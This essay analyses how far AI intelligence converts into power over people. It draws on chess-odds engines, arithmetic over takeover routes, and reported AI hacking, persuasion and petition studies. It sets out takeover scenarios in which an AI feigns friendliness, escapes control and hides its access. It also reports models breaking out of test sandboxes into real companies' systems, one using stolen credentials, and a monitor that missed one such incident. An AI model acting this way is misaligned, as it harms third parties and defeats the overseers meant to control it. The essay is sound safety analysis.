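"Carlsen would beat you at chess" specifies an actor (Carlsen), a domain (you) and a scope (losing a game of chess), but not the means. Baldwin's rule requires a statement about power to specify or imply only its scope and domain, while the Sprouts also wanted the means. So the chess example doesn't count against Baldwin's rule, but it does show that a claim about power can be well founded without describing how the actor would win. That is a real concession to people who expect a superintelligence to win.

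"Everyone dies" also has a clear domain and outcome, but summaries differ on what the easy call is. Adler's account includes everyone's death in it, while AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes it as losing control of the AI, with consequences that threaten humanity's survival. Losing control of an AI is much easier to predict than extinction, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for the other.

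Chess also fixes several things that vary in the real world. Each player has a single opponent, who makes every move for the other side. Each wants checkmate and knows that the other does too. The rules list every legal move, so neither player can bribe the other, switch off the lights or ask a friend for help. Both sides start with the same pieces. Under these conditions, skill is almost the only thing that can affect the result, so a gap in skill is enough to predict the winner.

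The prediction also has a long record behind it. Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise and fall with their results, and a player whose opponent is rated d points higher can expect to score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player rated 1100 who faces an engine rated 3549 gives up 2,449 points, and E is about one in 1.3 million. Nobody has a rating for contests between an AI and a government, because there have been no series of such contests to calculate it from.

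Yudkowsky and Soares rely on more than the chess argument. *Resources for Chapter 6*, the online supplement to the chapter "We'd Lose" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists questions that the chapter takes up, including how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone and whether it would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage. These questions are about how intelligence is converted into power, and can't be settled by the chess argument. A review in Lawfare lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity as one of three questions the book leaves open.

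### Playing with pieces missing

Chess players have long made unequal games interesting by giving *odds*, meaning that the stronger player starts with pieces missing. These games are a small-scale test of how much skill can make up for a lack of resources.

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, used it to test a remark by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and said that you just can't expect to win against a superior opponent. titotal, whose rating was roughly 1100, played Stockfish 14, the engine rated 3549 in the calculation above. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, it won about half. Without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before titotal managed a draw, and titotal needed about 30 more to get a win. Without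 only a knight, it won every time.

titotal's method was to avoid big mistakes and to exchange pieces whenever possible. In the usual scoring, a full set of pieces is worth 39 points and a set without the queen is worth 30, so titotal began with 30 per cent more. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the totals fall to 27 and 18, and the advantage grows to 50 per cent. There are also fewer pieces left with which to set traps. The extra rook was less useful because a rook starts in the corner and usually matters late in the game, by which time Stockfish had won back most of the difference.

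A resource is also worth more to a player who knows how to use it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimated that an extra knight made up for about 600 rating points when he played his students, but might make up for only 50 between average eight-year-olds, because children that weak give pieces away all the time. As a child, titotal often lost to a father who had started without his queen. Similarly, the value of humanity's armies and factories against a superintelligence would depend on how well people used them.

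Several readers pointed out a serious weakness in the experiment. Stockfish chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best reply. When it is a queen down, nearly every line it examines loses against perfect play, and its search does not favor the lines in which a human would probably go wrong. titotal suspected this, and suggested that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds by picking positions that a particular opponent would find difficult.

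Programmers have since built engines that do this. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, describes how they further trained Leela Chess Zero, a neural network engine, on games in which it started without a knight against another engine that imitated strong human players. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the result using rock-paper-scissors. Choosing each option a third of the time protects you against any opponent, but if your opponent always plays rock, you should play paper, even though this exposes you to scissors. Leela likewise retreats from exchanges and steers into pawn formations that people have rarely seen. An opponent as strong as Leela would probably punish some of these moves, but humans often don't.

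Grandmasters used to beat chess engines when given an extra knight. *Leela vs GM David Navara* (Naphthalin, 2024) lists four such matches against versions of Komodo, and the grandmaster won all four. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), Kaufman, who now helps run the Leela odds engines, reports the results of Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world. Leela Chess Zero reports later tests in *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

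| Engine starts without | Human side | Human's starting time | Engine–human score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | four grandmasters, 2020–22 | 15 minutes | 8–19 | Naphthalin |
| a knight | grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes | 15–3 | Marcogio9 |
| a knight | Nakamura | a few minutes | 14–2 | Kaufman |
| a rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes | 9.5–4.5 | Kaufman |
| a rook | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | 90 minutes | 22–9 | Leela Chess Zero |
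| its queen (the human lacks a knight) | grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes | 14–20 | Leela Chess Zero |

In the last of these tests, grandmasters and international masters (the next title down) played more than 400 games, and only Xiong came out ahead. titotal, rated about 1100, easily beat a Stockfish that had no queen, but Leela Chess Zero reports that a human needs to be nearly as strong as an international master, or roughly 2400, to break even in fast games against the Leela engine that starts without its queen.

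Extra time also helps people a lot. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that they play about 600 rating points better against the rook-odds engine with 90 minutes than with three. Even so, everyone in Jerusalem who beat it from a rook ahead played with at least 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with over 90 per cent.

Online results probably overstate the engine's strength a little. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning stop playing or choose a harder setting, and that many copy the engine's fast pace and so play worse than usual. The engine still loses when its handicap is large. One reader, who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess in their life, beat it within nine games when it played without its bishops and knights. The reader's explanation was that superhuman search helps much less when there are few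 moves to search.

Skill can therefore replace much more material than the first experiment suggested. How much depends on whether the stronger player has trained for that handicap and that kind of opponent, and on how long the weaker player has to think. Skill still has a limit, since a player with only a king can't give checkmate. Stockfish's losses without its queen couldn't show where that limit was, and it may be higher than results from present engines suggest.

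*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a position in which White has extra pieces but no way through, so Black can draw by moving the king back and forth. A beginner can see this, but Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White. The post concludes that an AI could take over the world without being better than people at everything, since Stockfish beats everyone despite such blind spots. That is right, but from the same position the beginner could also hold a draw against the best player in the world.

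### Why the rate does not carry over

These results don't show how many soldiers would make up for how much intelligence. titotal says we can learn very little from the experiment about what would count as an extra queen in a conflict with an AI. Secret information, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side. But if people caught the AI early, the difference in resources could be far larger than in any chess game, since the AI might face all the world's armies while still depending on people for electricity.

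A reader objected that an intelligent AI would conceal the conflict until it was sure to win. In the chess example, the engine starts a piece down against an opponent who is trying to win from the first move. An AI might instead spend years getting rich and making itself useful before it did anything that people would recognize as hostile. This is one of the best reasons to think that chess understates the danger, but it assumes that the AI can hide its aims from people who are looking for them and that nobody replaces it in the meantime.

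Other differences favour people. The chess players were not allowed to use an engine of their own, but a government fighting an AI would certainly consult other AIs. titotal suggests that people with help from a weaker but more controllable AI might defeat a much more intelligent one.

The Leela engines also had a great deal of practice. Their designers trained them against a good imitation of a strong human player, and by December 2025 the engines had played over a million games online. An AI might know a lot about individual people from reading so much of their writing and talking with so many of them. It would have far less evidence of how a dozen governments behave once they realize an AI is trying to overthrow them, and it could not learn by failing the first few hundred times.

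### When one route is enough

A critic who asks for a plan usually gets one with several steps and then doubts one of them. Suppose that a plan has five steps, that all of them are necessary, and that each has a 0.8 chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have succeeded. The plan as a whole works with probability

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

so it will probably fail, although each step will probably succeed. The reply is that the AI needs only one plan to work. If there are ten independent routes to takeover and each has a 0.1 chance, the chance that at least one works is

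1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Someone could go through all ten, correctly judge each of them to be unlikely, and be wrong to conclude that a takeover is unlikely.

The assumption that the routes are independent does most of the work here. Suppose that half the time a shared obstacle blocks all ten, for example because the AI's developer notices what it is doing and shuts it down. Otherwise each route works with probability 0.2. Each route by itself still has a 0.1 chance, but the total is now

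0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.45

More generally, if q is the chance that no shared obstacle gets in the way, r is the chance that a given route then works, and n is the number of routes,

P = q × [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ]

More routes bring P closer to q but never above it. With q at 0.5, a thousand routes are hardly better than twenty. Once n is large, only q matters much, yet arguments for takeover often stress how many routes there might be, including ones nobody has thought of. An unknown route might well avoid an obstacle that blocks the known ones, but it is harder to see how any route could avoid needing working computers and electricity, which people control at the start.

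Our uncertainty about how useful intelligence is can link the routes in the same way. Suppose a person thinks there is a 0.1 chance that intelligence is so useful that every route would work, and that otherwise none would. They would give each route a 0.1 chance, and the chance that at least one works would also be 0.1. So ten routes with a 0.1 chance each can give a 0.65, 0.45 or 0.1 chance that at least one works, depending on what they have in common.

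The calculation also treats the routes as free attempts. If the AI had to try them one after another, and each failure carried an even chance of getting it shut down for good, its total chance would be

0.1 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + … + 0.45⁹) ≈ 0.18

because after each attempt there is only a 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 chance that it has failed and can try again. But a critic who multiplies steps can make the opposite mistake. A good planner prefers steps that have substitutes. If each of the five steps had an independent backup that was just as likely to work, each would succeed with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and the plan with probability 0.96⁵, or about 0.82. The arithmetic can't tell us which picture is right. It does tell us what to look for, which is the obstacles that many routes share and the steps for which there is no substitute.

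### Using one skill to gain the rest

An AI might be much better in some fields than in others. It could write software better than anyone, for example, but be unable to persuade people to do even simple things. *Superintelligence 8* summarizes Bostrom as answering that skill in one field can produce skill in others. An AI that was good at AI research might build itself better social skills.

In the takeover scenario that follows, researchers first build an AI that helps improve itself. The AI then comes to do most of the work of improving itself, and perhaps acquires whichever of the six superpowers it still lacks. Next it prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly and escaping human control if it needs to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition.

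The early part of this story is easier to believe than when Bostrom told it in 2014, because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. But the AI still has to use its research skill to build a new system, which takes computing power and either its developers' permission or their failure to notice. To give the new system social skills, the AI needs evidence of how people react, which it may already have plenty of or may get by talking to its users. These steps mostly require resources and time, and people matter because they could interrupt the process.

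The later part differs because social skill becomes influence only when somebody responds. An AI could improve its persuasiveness without limit and still fail to persuade an official who never talks to it. So the argument answers the objection that a superintelligence might be too specialized well, but it does not show that skills turn into control over people as easily as they turn into other skills.

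Readers of the guide argued about a version in which the AI's first skill is trading. One feared that an AI good only at trading shares might gather a large part of the world's wealth. Another answered that the world would rather close the stock markets permanently than let a single actor dominate them, and that anyone who wanted shares would then have to sign for them in person. A third thought that the AI could make up for its lack of other skills by using the money to hire people.

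The outcome here depends largely on timing. If the AI has already spent its profits on chips and salaries when the markets close, it keeps the chips and whatever its employees have built. If most of its wealth is still in shares, people can refuse to honour its claim to them. A shipping company run by the same AI might be harder to shut out, because the public would go short of goods. The AI's wealth gives it more influence when people would lose more by refusing to deal with it.

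Bostrom also argues that a rather modest set of skills would be enough for almost anything. He defines a threshold that a set of skills passes if a *wise singleton* with those skills could take over much of the reachable universe. A singleton is an agent that is internally coordinated and has no opponents, and a wise one is patient and careful about risks to its survival. He thinks the threshold is low and that human intelligence already passes it. This is plausible, given enough time, but the definition assumes that the agent has no opponents, so the argument doesn't explain how an agent would reach that position.

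Human history fits both sides of the argument. People often say that humans rule over chimpanzees because we are smarter, and AISafety.info adds that we would win even if chimpanzees were as numerous as we are. A reader of the guide observed that humans 20,000 years ago were about as intelligent as we are but had far less power, because they lacked the knowledge that later generations built up. Another replied that Stone Age people had still spread over the whole planet, which chimpanzees never managed. Intelligence seems to have allowed humans to gain other abilities, but it took them a very long time. An AI would start with most of what people have written down, so it could skip much of that wait, but it would still need time to run experiments and build factories.

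### Skill, resources and the choice of target

The central disagreement is over why large resources so often fail to bring power. If they fail because their owners use them badly, a superintelligence would remove the cause, since it would hardly ever use anything badly. Baldwin thinks they fail because a resource that suits one target and issue may not suit another. He treats skill as "just another resource", so on his view even a great deal of skill is useful against some targets and useless against others.

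Baldwin gives the example of B, a masochist, on whom even a skilful threat of a beating would not work. He adds that we can't say anything about how well a threat might work without first assuming whether the target is a coward or a masochist.

A superintelligence, though, would probably find out that B was a masochist and adapt. It might promise to beat him if he obeyed, or threaten to withhold a beating if he didn't. Skill at making threats may be just another resource, as Baldwin says, but skill at working out what will move a particular person is useful with both cowards and masochists. Because this skill guides the choice of resources, it is far more fungible than the resources themselves.

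But understanding someone does not by itself add to the options available. Suppose A could threaten B, pay him or argue with him, and these would raise the chance that B does what A wants by 0, 0.1 and 0.3 respectively. If A picks at random, the average increase is about 0.13. If A understands B perfectly, A argues and gets 0.3. Perfect understanding more than doubles A's power, but to get beyond 0.3, A has to find a fourth option or change B's situation. A superintelligence would be good at that too, but how far it could go depends on B. It would have much less opportunity to influence an engineer who has decided never to act on its messages than one who chats with it all day.

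The chess engines support a position somewhere between the two. Leela's odd moves work because it has learned how people go wrong, so part of its skill is fitted to human opponents. Kaufman thinks this part is still useful against other engines, because the side with less material should avoid even exchanges whoever the opponent is. He says the odds engines do far better than normal ones against programs that imitate people, and expects a smaller but still clear advantage against traditional engines. Some of what Leela learned from one kind of target therefore carries over to another, though probably not all of it.

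The hardest case for Baldwin is an agent that can choose its targets and its issues. In the examples that he used for his paradox, the strong side was stuck with both. The United States could not decide to fight somebody other than North Vietnam and count that as winning the war. An AI that wanted more computing power would have no such problem. If a supplier refused to deal with it, it could ask the next one. Suppose that it approached 200 suppliers and each had only a 0.05 chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one agreed would be

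1 − 0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99997

An AI in this position hardly needs fungible resources, because it can look for people who will respond to the resources it has. We could confidently predict that it would get its computers, even if we didn't know who would supply them. The chess-style argument is strongest here, and it would be unreasonable to demand the supplier's name in advance.

The freedom to choose disappears when the goal itself picks out the targets. If the AI's plan requires all nine nuclear-armed states to stand down, and each would do so with a probability of 0.9, the chance that they all do is

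0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

The AI is eighteen times as likely to succeed with each government as it was with each supplier, yet it is much less likely to get what it needs. If a government refuses, the AI can't turn to another one instead, although it may be able to change who governs or find a plan that needs fewer governments. Extinction is an even more demanding goal, because it requires everyone to die.

The AI's opponents can also choose whom it has to deal with and on what issue. A supplier's decision to sell some computers concerns nobody else until a government decides that it is a matter of national security. The AI then has to deal with that government on that issue, whether or not it would have chosen to.

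## What AI systems have been shown to do, and to whom

AI systems have broken into computer networks, changed people's opinions and got people to sign petitions. Dahl's measure of power compares how likely each of these outcomes is when the AI acts and when it doesn't. Test results nearly always include the first probability. The second is zero by design in some tests, measured carefully in a few experiments, and unknown for attacks on real companies.

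### Breaking into networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, tests AI models on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), these two OpenAI models compromised its hardest range in every run they completed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports 12 successes out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, and none for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and had not deliberately left a way in, as it had in earlier ranges.

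Here the actor is GPT-6.2 Astra without its usual cyber safeguards, the domain is one simulated network, and the outcome is a break-in. Nobody else attacks a simulation, so the chance of a break-in without the model is zero, and M is close to 1. Twelve successes in twelve runs are still compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate as low as

0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

Every run attacked the same network, so more runs like these would narrow this range but provide no evidence about other networks. One run against each of twelve networks would have been more informative about the domain.

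A setup error also helped the models by giving them more access to internal systems than AISI intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold in the network would. No security staff were watching. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI plans to run separate tests for an attacker outside the network and one with a foothold.

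A test by the security company Irregular covers many more targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real systems (38 per cent), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 per cent). An attacker who switched from the older model to the newer one would therefore have gained 23 percentage points. The baseline is another model rather than no attack, so the difference isn't quite M, but it is a useful measure of what the new model added. The test also shows how much success depends on the target, since a model that succeeded in every completed run on AISI's hardest range failed most of Irregular's challenges.

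Models have also entered real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be closed off from the outside world. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of an isolated test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reported a fourth in September. In each case a Claude model was looking for hidden information on a fictional company's machines. The model had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

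Claude Opus 4.7 got into the systems of a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had already entered third parties' systems in January.

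Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet after AISI had connected it deliberately rather than by mistake.

These incidents show that AI systems can break into some real companies, but they don't yield a success rate. We can't calculate one from three incidents in 141,006 runs without knowing how many runs included an attempt on a real company. Nor can we use the research model's one success in 9,000 scanned systems, because scanning a system is only a way of looking for an opening. We also don't know how likely a break-in was without the models. Anthropic wrote in July that the models had used basic techniques against weak defences. Human criminals look for weak defences too, so some of these companies might have had a break-in within the year anyway. If so, the models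 mainly changed when it happened and who did it.

The security company is an unusual case because Claude Mythos 5 did not know the company existed when it published the package. On the reading of Dahl that includes accidental influence, the model had power over the company as soon as the company's scanner ran the code, but on Baldwin's reading it had none until it began to use the credentials. The model was able to get into the company's database, but it had earlier tried several ways to get the few dollars it needed for a phone number and failed at all of them.

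People have also been using AI to attack organisations, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described in November 2026 in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen a marked rise since September, but that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. The agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. If so, the attackers had a lot of power over organisations that neglected basic security and very little over the rest. The size of each group depends on what the organisations themselves do, and better AI increases the harm to those that neglect the basics.

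The Zero Energy result seems to contradict this, because AISI's range followed many standard defensive practices and the models got in anyway. But the NCSC was writing about attackers who mostly relied on cheap open models or on resold access to other models, and GPT-6.2 Astra may be much better than those. The NCSC also noted that current AI attack tools are noisy and easy to detect, which helps only organisations that monitor their systems. Its tone changed in December, after AISI published its result. In its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, the NCSC wrote that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

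OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, its highest level, and AISI thinks its results support the rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. The first criterion has a broad domain. The second doesn't specify how many targets or whether they must be real, so success against a single simulated network can count as evidence that a model meets it. Two models rated "Critical" could therefore differ enormously in how many organisations they threaten.

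### Changing minds

Persuasion experiments are better than most hacking tests at measuring what would have happened anyway. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human persuaders argue by text for positions on British policy. The experiments on opinions covered 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, including control conversations in which an AI chatted about something unrelated to politics. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

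| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 to 14 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. For the coached round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written in their place. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the average for AI.

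How much power this shows depends on the baseline. A campaign that would otherwise have sent nobody gains 13 or 14 points by using AI, while one that would have sent professional canvassers gains about six. These points are not probabilities, and someone who moves from 40 to 53 out of 100 may not act any differently. A more telling figure is that 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various kinds of human. To calculate M for "ends up in favour", we would need the percentage of opponents who changed sides after the neutral chat.

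Most of the AI's advantage over people came from the volume of text it produced. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false. The AI's power over these people therefore depended on their reading long messages, which they did for a median of 14 minutes as paid volunteers. It may not have the same power over an official who reads only the first two lines of an email.

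The effects also faded. The researchers contacted participants again after a median of ten months, and among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger project, found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Such fading would matter little to someone trying to win a referendum next week, but a ruler who needs people to stay loyal for decades would have to keep persuading them.

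### Getting people to act

Persuaders may want to change what people do as well as what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could get people to sign real petitions on issues such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation. The researchers collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. People the AI tried to persuade were more likely to sign than people who had a neutral chat with an AI, by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

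These figures fit Dahl's formula, with M at 0.128 and 0.197. The actor is a set of leading AI models, the domain is British adults who agreed to take a paid survey, and the scope is signing one of eight petitions. The larger figure is close to the 0.2 assumed in the earlier legislature example, where an AI raised each undecided member's chance of voting yes from 0.4 to 0.6. But members of a legislature answer to party leaders, voters and lobbyists, and can lose their seats over a vote. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the actions they measured take little effort.

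AI also raised money. In the experiment with professional canvassers, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Participants who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new choice and detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

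The petition experiments found no sign that AIs that are better at changing opinions are also better at changing behaviour. Across 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, the effect on support for a petition had almost no correlation with the effect on signing it (r = 0.05). A second study found a similarly weak correlation across eight strategies (r = 0.18). With so few data points, a moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed. The result is more credible, though, because supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight strategies at getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points.

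Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who already did. Getting those supporters to sign is still power, because they would not have signed otherwise, but it is power to get sympathizers to do something easy. An AI trying to turn soldiers against their own government would mostly be dealing with people who did not already sympathize.

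In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and their colleagues also gave AI models information about the person they were talking to, such as their age, politics and existing views. On average, this increased persuasion by only 0.43 points. So far, giving people many arguments has helped much more than tailoring the arguments to them. But these models date from 2025 or earlier, and a superintelligence might learn far more from the same facts or find more useful ones.

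### Seeing what will happen

Forecasting is one of the abilities people have in mind when they imagine an AI outmanoeuvring everyone. A contest can score AI systems against professional forecasters, which gives a clear baseline, but it doesn't test whether the systems have power over anyone.

A bot that correctly predicts a minister's resignation has not caused it. M, the bot's power over the minister, is zero unless somebody reads the forecast and acts differently. Foresight is therefore a power resource, like money or information, and its owner still has to use it on someone. For example, a speculator could bet on the resignation, or a blackmailer could approach the minister beforehand.

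Even as a resource, predicting events is different from predicting the effects of one's own actions. Suppose that forecasters put the chance that a government will give up a disputed island this year at 0.3, and the chance that a rival will threaten it over the island at 0.1. If the threat would make no difference, the probabilities might be

0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.3

so M for the threat is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. If the threat would work well, they might be

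0.1 × 0.93 + 0.9 × 0.23 = 0.3

and M is 0.93 − 0.23 = 0.7. A forecaster could get the 0.3 exactly right without knowing which of these worlds it was in. Someone who is deciding whether to make the threat needs to know, and a contest that scores only forecasts of what happens doesn't test that knowledge directly. An AI that forecasts well may well have it, since a good forecaster has to understand what moves governments, but that is a further inference.

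### Doing research

Research is on nearly every list of skills that might make an AI powerful. But a new idea changes little until somebody has tested it, so an AI that speeds up only the thinking may not speed up discovery much.

Suppose that a project takes 40 weeks of reading, planning and analysis and 60 weeks in the laboratory. An AI that does the first part ten times as fast shortens the project from 100 weeks to

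40/10 + 60 = 64

If the first part took no time, the project would still take 60 weeks. To finish sooner, the AI would need to choose experiments so well that it needs fewer, or get people to build more laboratories and let it use them.

This limit is more serious in some subjects than in others. A computer can check a mathematical proof, and software can often test other software, so AI may speed up those kinds of research from beginning to end. A new drug has to be tested in patients, who must agree to take it. An AI's power to make discoveries is therefore likely to grow fastest where it needs the fewest people, and slowest where it needs laboratories, volunteers and permits.

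### Does success in one field predict success in another?

AI systems' abilities have been rising together. The systems improved quickly at hacking during 2026, and they now out-persuade elite debaters, whom earlier systems could not match. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the best persuader in the experiments against expert humans, and an early version of it broke into real systems. One might infer, perhaps wrongly, that whatever makes a model good at one of these tasks also makes it good at the others, including tasks nobody has tested.

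Another possible explanation is that developers train each new model on more data and more kinds of task, so several skills can improve at once without one producing another. A rough comparison from the 2025 persuasion experiments suggests that general improvements helped, but that later training could matter more. Among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for the original training was associated with a 1.83-point increase in persuasion. Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, the increase was 0.32 points, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was more persuasive (11.8 points) than GPT-4.5 (10.5 points), which is thought to be a much larger model.

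Even within a field, success at one task has not always carried over to another. The best methods for changing opinions were not the best for getting signatures, and AI succeeded completely against Zero Energy but failed many of Irregular's challenges. Both cases involved roughly the same ability, but the target or the required outcome differed.

A better test would rank the same models on hacking, persuasion, forecasting and research and compare the rankings, much as Dahl and his colleagues compared senators' influence on foreign policy and taxes. If the rankings agreed closely, it would be reasonable to expect a new model that excelled at three of these to do well at the fourth. It would be less reasonable to expect it to win an election. Patel's doubt about the link between technical skill and political power is about whether people will accept someone's authority. These tests don't measure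 that, or whether a government would surrender to a threat.

### Targets that fight back

Nobody was defending Zero Energy while the models attacked it. The AISI team has made the same point about its ranges more generally: besides lacking active defenders, AISI notes, they don't penalize a model for setting off alarms. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a security team has a 5 per cent chance in every hour of noticing an intruder and throwing it out. The chance that an attack lasting t hours finishes undisturbed is 0.95ᵗ. For the times in the AISI test, this gives

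GPT-6 Astra, 42.6 hours: 0.95^42.6 ≈ 0.11

GPT-6.2 Astra, 15.4 hours: 0.95^15.4 ≈ 0.45

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, 5.3 hours: 0.95^5.3 ≈ 0.76

The two models were equally successful against the undefended network, but the faster one would succeed about four times as often against this hypothetical team. The 5 per cent figure is invented, and a real team's chances of catching an attacker would depend on how much detectable activity the attacker produced. A model with information that the network was being monitored might also work more slowly and less conspicuously, or attack at night.

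AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models could probably do more than the test required. That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, but not of their power over a company with an alert security team. That power could be higher or lower than the test result suggests.

Real defenders were not always more attentive. The first two companies that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. But the Python repository's security systems removed Claude Mythos 5's package after about an hour, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it began its review. Anthropic also tested its newer safeguards against the incidents. The filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but a monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning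 led the monitor to treat the real internet as a simulation. A target with its own AI is therefore harder to attack in some ways, but that AI can be fooled. Martin reports that David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because autonomous defence isn't yet mature enough to rely on.

In the persuasion experiments, only the persuaders got help. Debaters had coaching, research time and bonuses, while the people they were trying to persuade read what the AI wrote alone, with no rival to argue the other side and no assistant to point out the false claims. In an election campaign, both sides could use the same AI, and there is no reason to expect each side to move the same voter 13 points its own way. An AI that nobody could match would keep its advantage, but only with people it could reach and who kept reading.

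The models in Anthropic's incidents were not trying very hard to win against people either. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise, no coordination between copies and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. A system that wanted to keep its access would presumably have tried to hide that access, and a company that knew of such a system would have been looking for it.

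## How much detail to demand, and from whom

A test of an AI system has a task and usually a particular target. It would be unreasonable to ask for the same detail in claims about superintelligence, which concern systems that nobody has built. People who make these claims also have some good reasons to resist specifying actors, issues and targets. I think we should still ask them to, but how much detail to ask for depends on how someone wants to use the claim.

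### Too many combinations

Even a crude list of cases gets long. With five kinds of actor, ten targets, ten outcomes, five levels of starting resources and four periods of time, there are

5 × 10 × 10 × 5 × 4 = 10,000

The Sprouts had this problem with states and dealt with it by ruling out some cases. Baldwin quotes their example of a military confrontation between Canada and the United States, which they considered too remote to study. They kept a "hard core of contingencies" that seemed likely to set the main patterns of international politics and in which the states' relative capabilities were not obvious. A case can therefore be left out if it is very unlikely or if its outcome is already clear. For example, there is no need to study whether a superintelligence could break into a badly defended company, because existing models have done it.

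Likelihood is a less reliable filter for AI than for states, since there is no record of past cases to judge it by. An unlikely case may also be worth keeping if it could end in extinction. With these changes, a core for AI might look like this:

| Who acts | Whom they must influence or get past | Outcome | What is not obvious |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that wants to keep running | its developer's staff, owners of other computers | copies run where the developer can't stop them | whether anyone notices in time |
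| A few people who control advanced AI | soldiers, officials, judges | they rule a country without its consent | how many people they still need |
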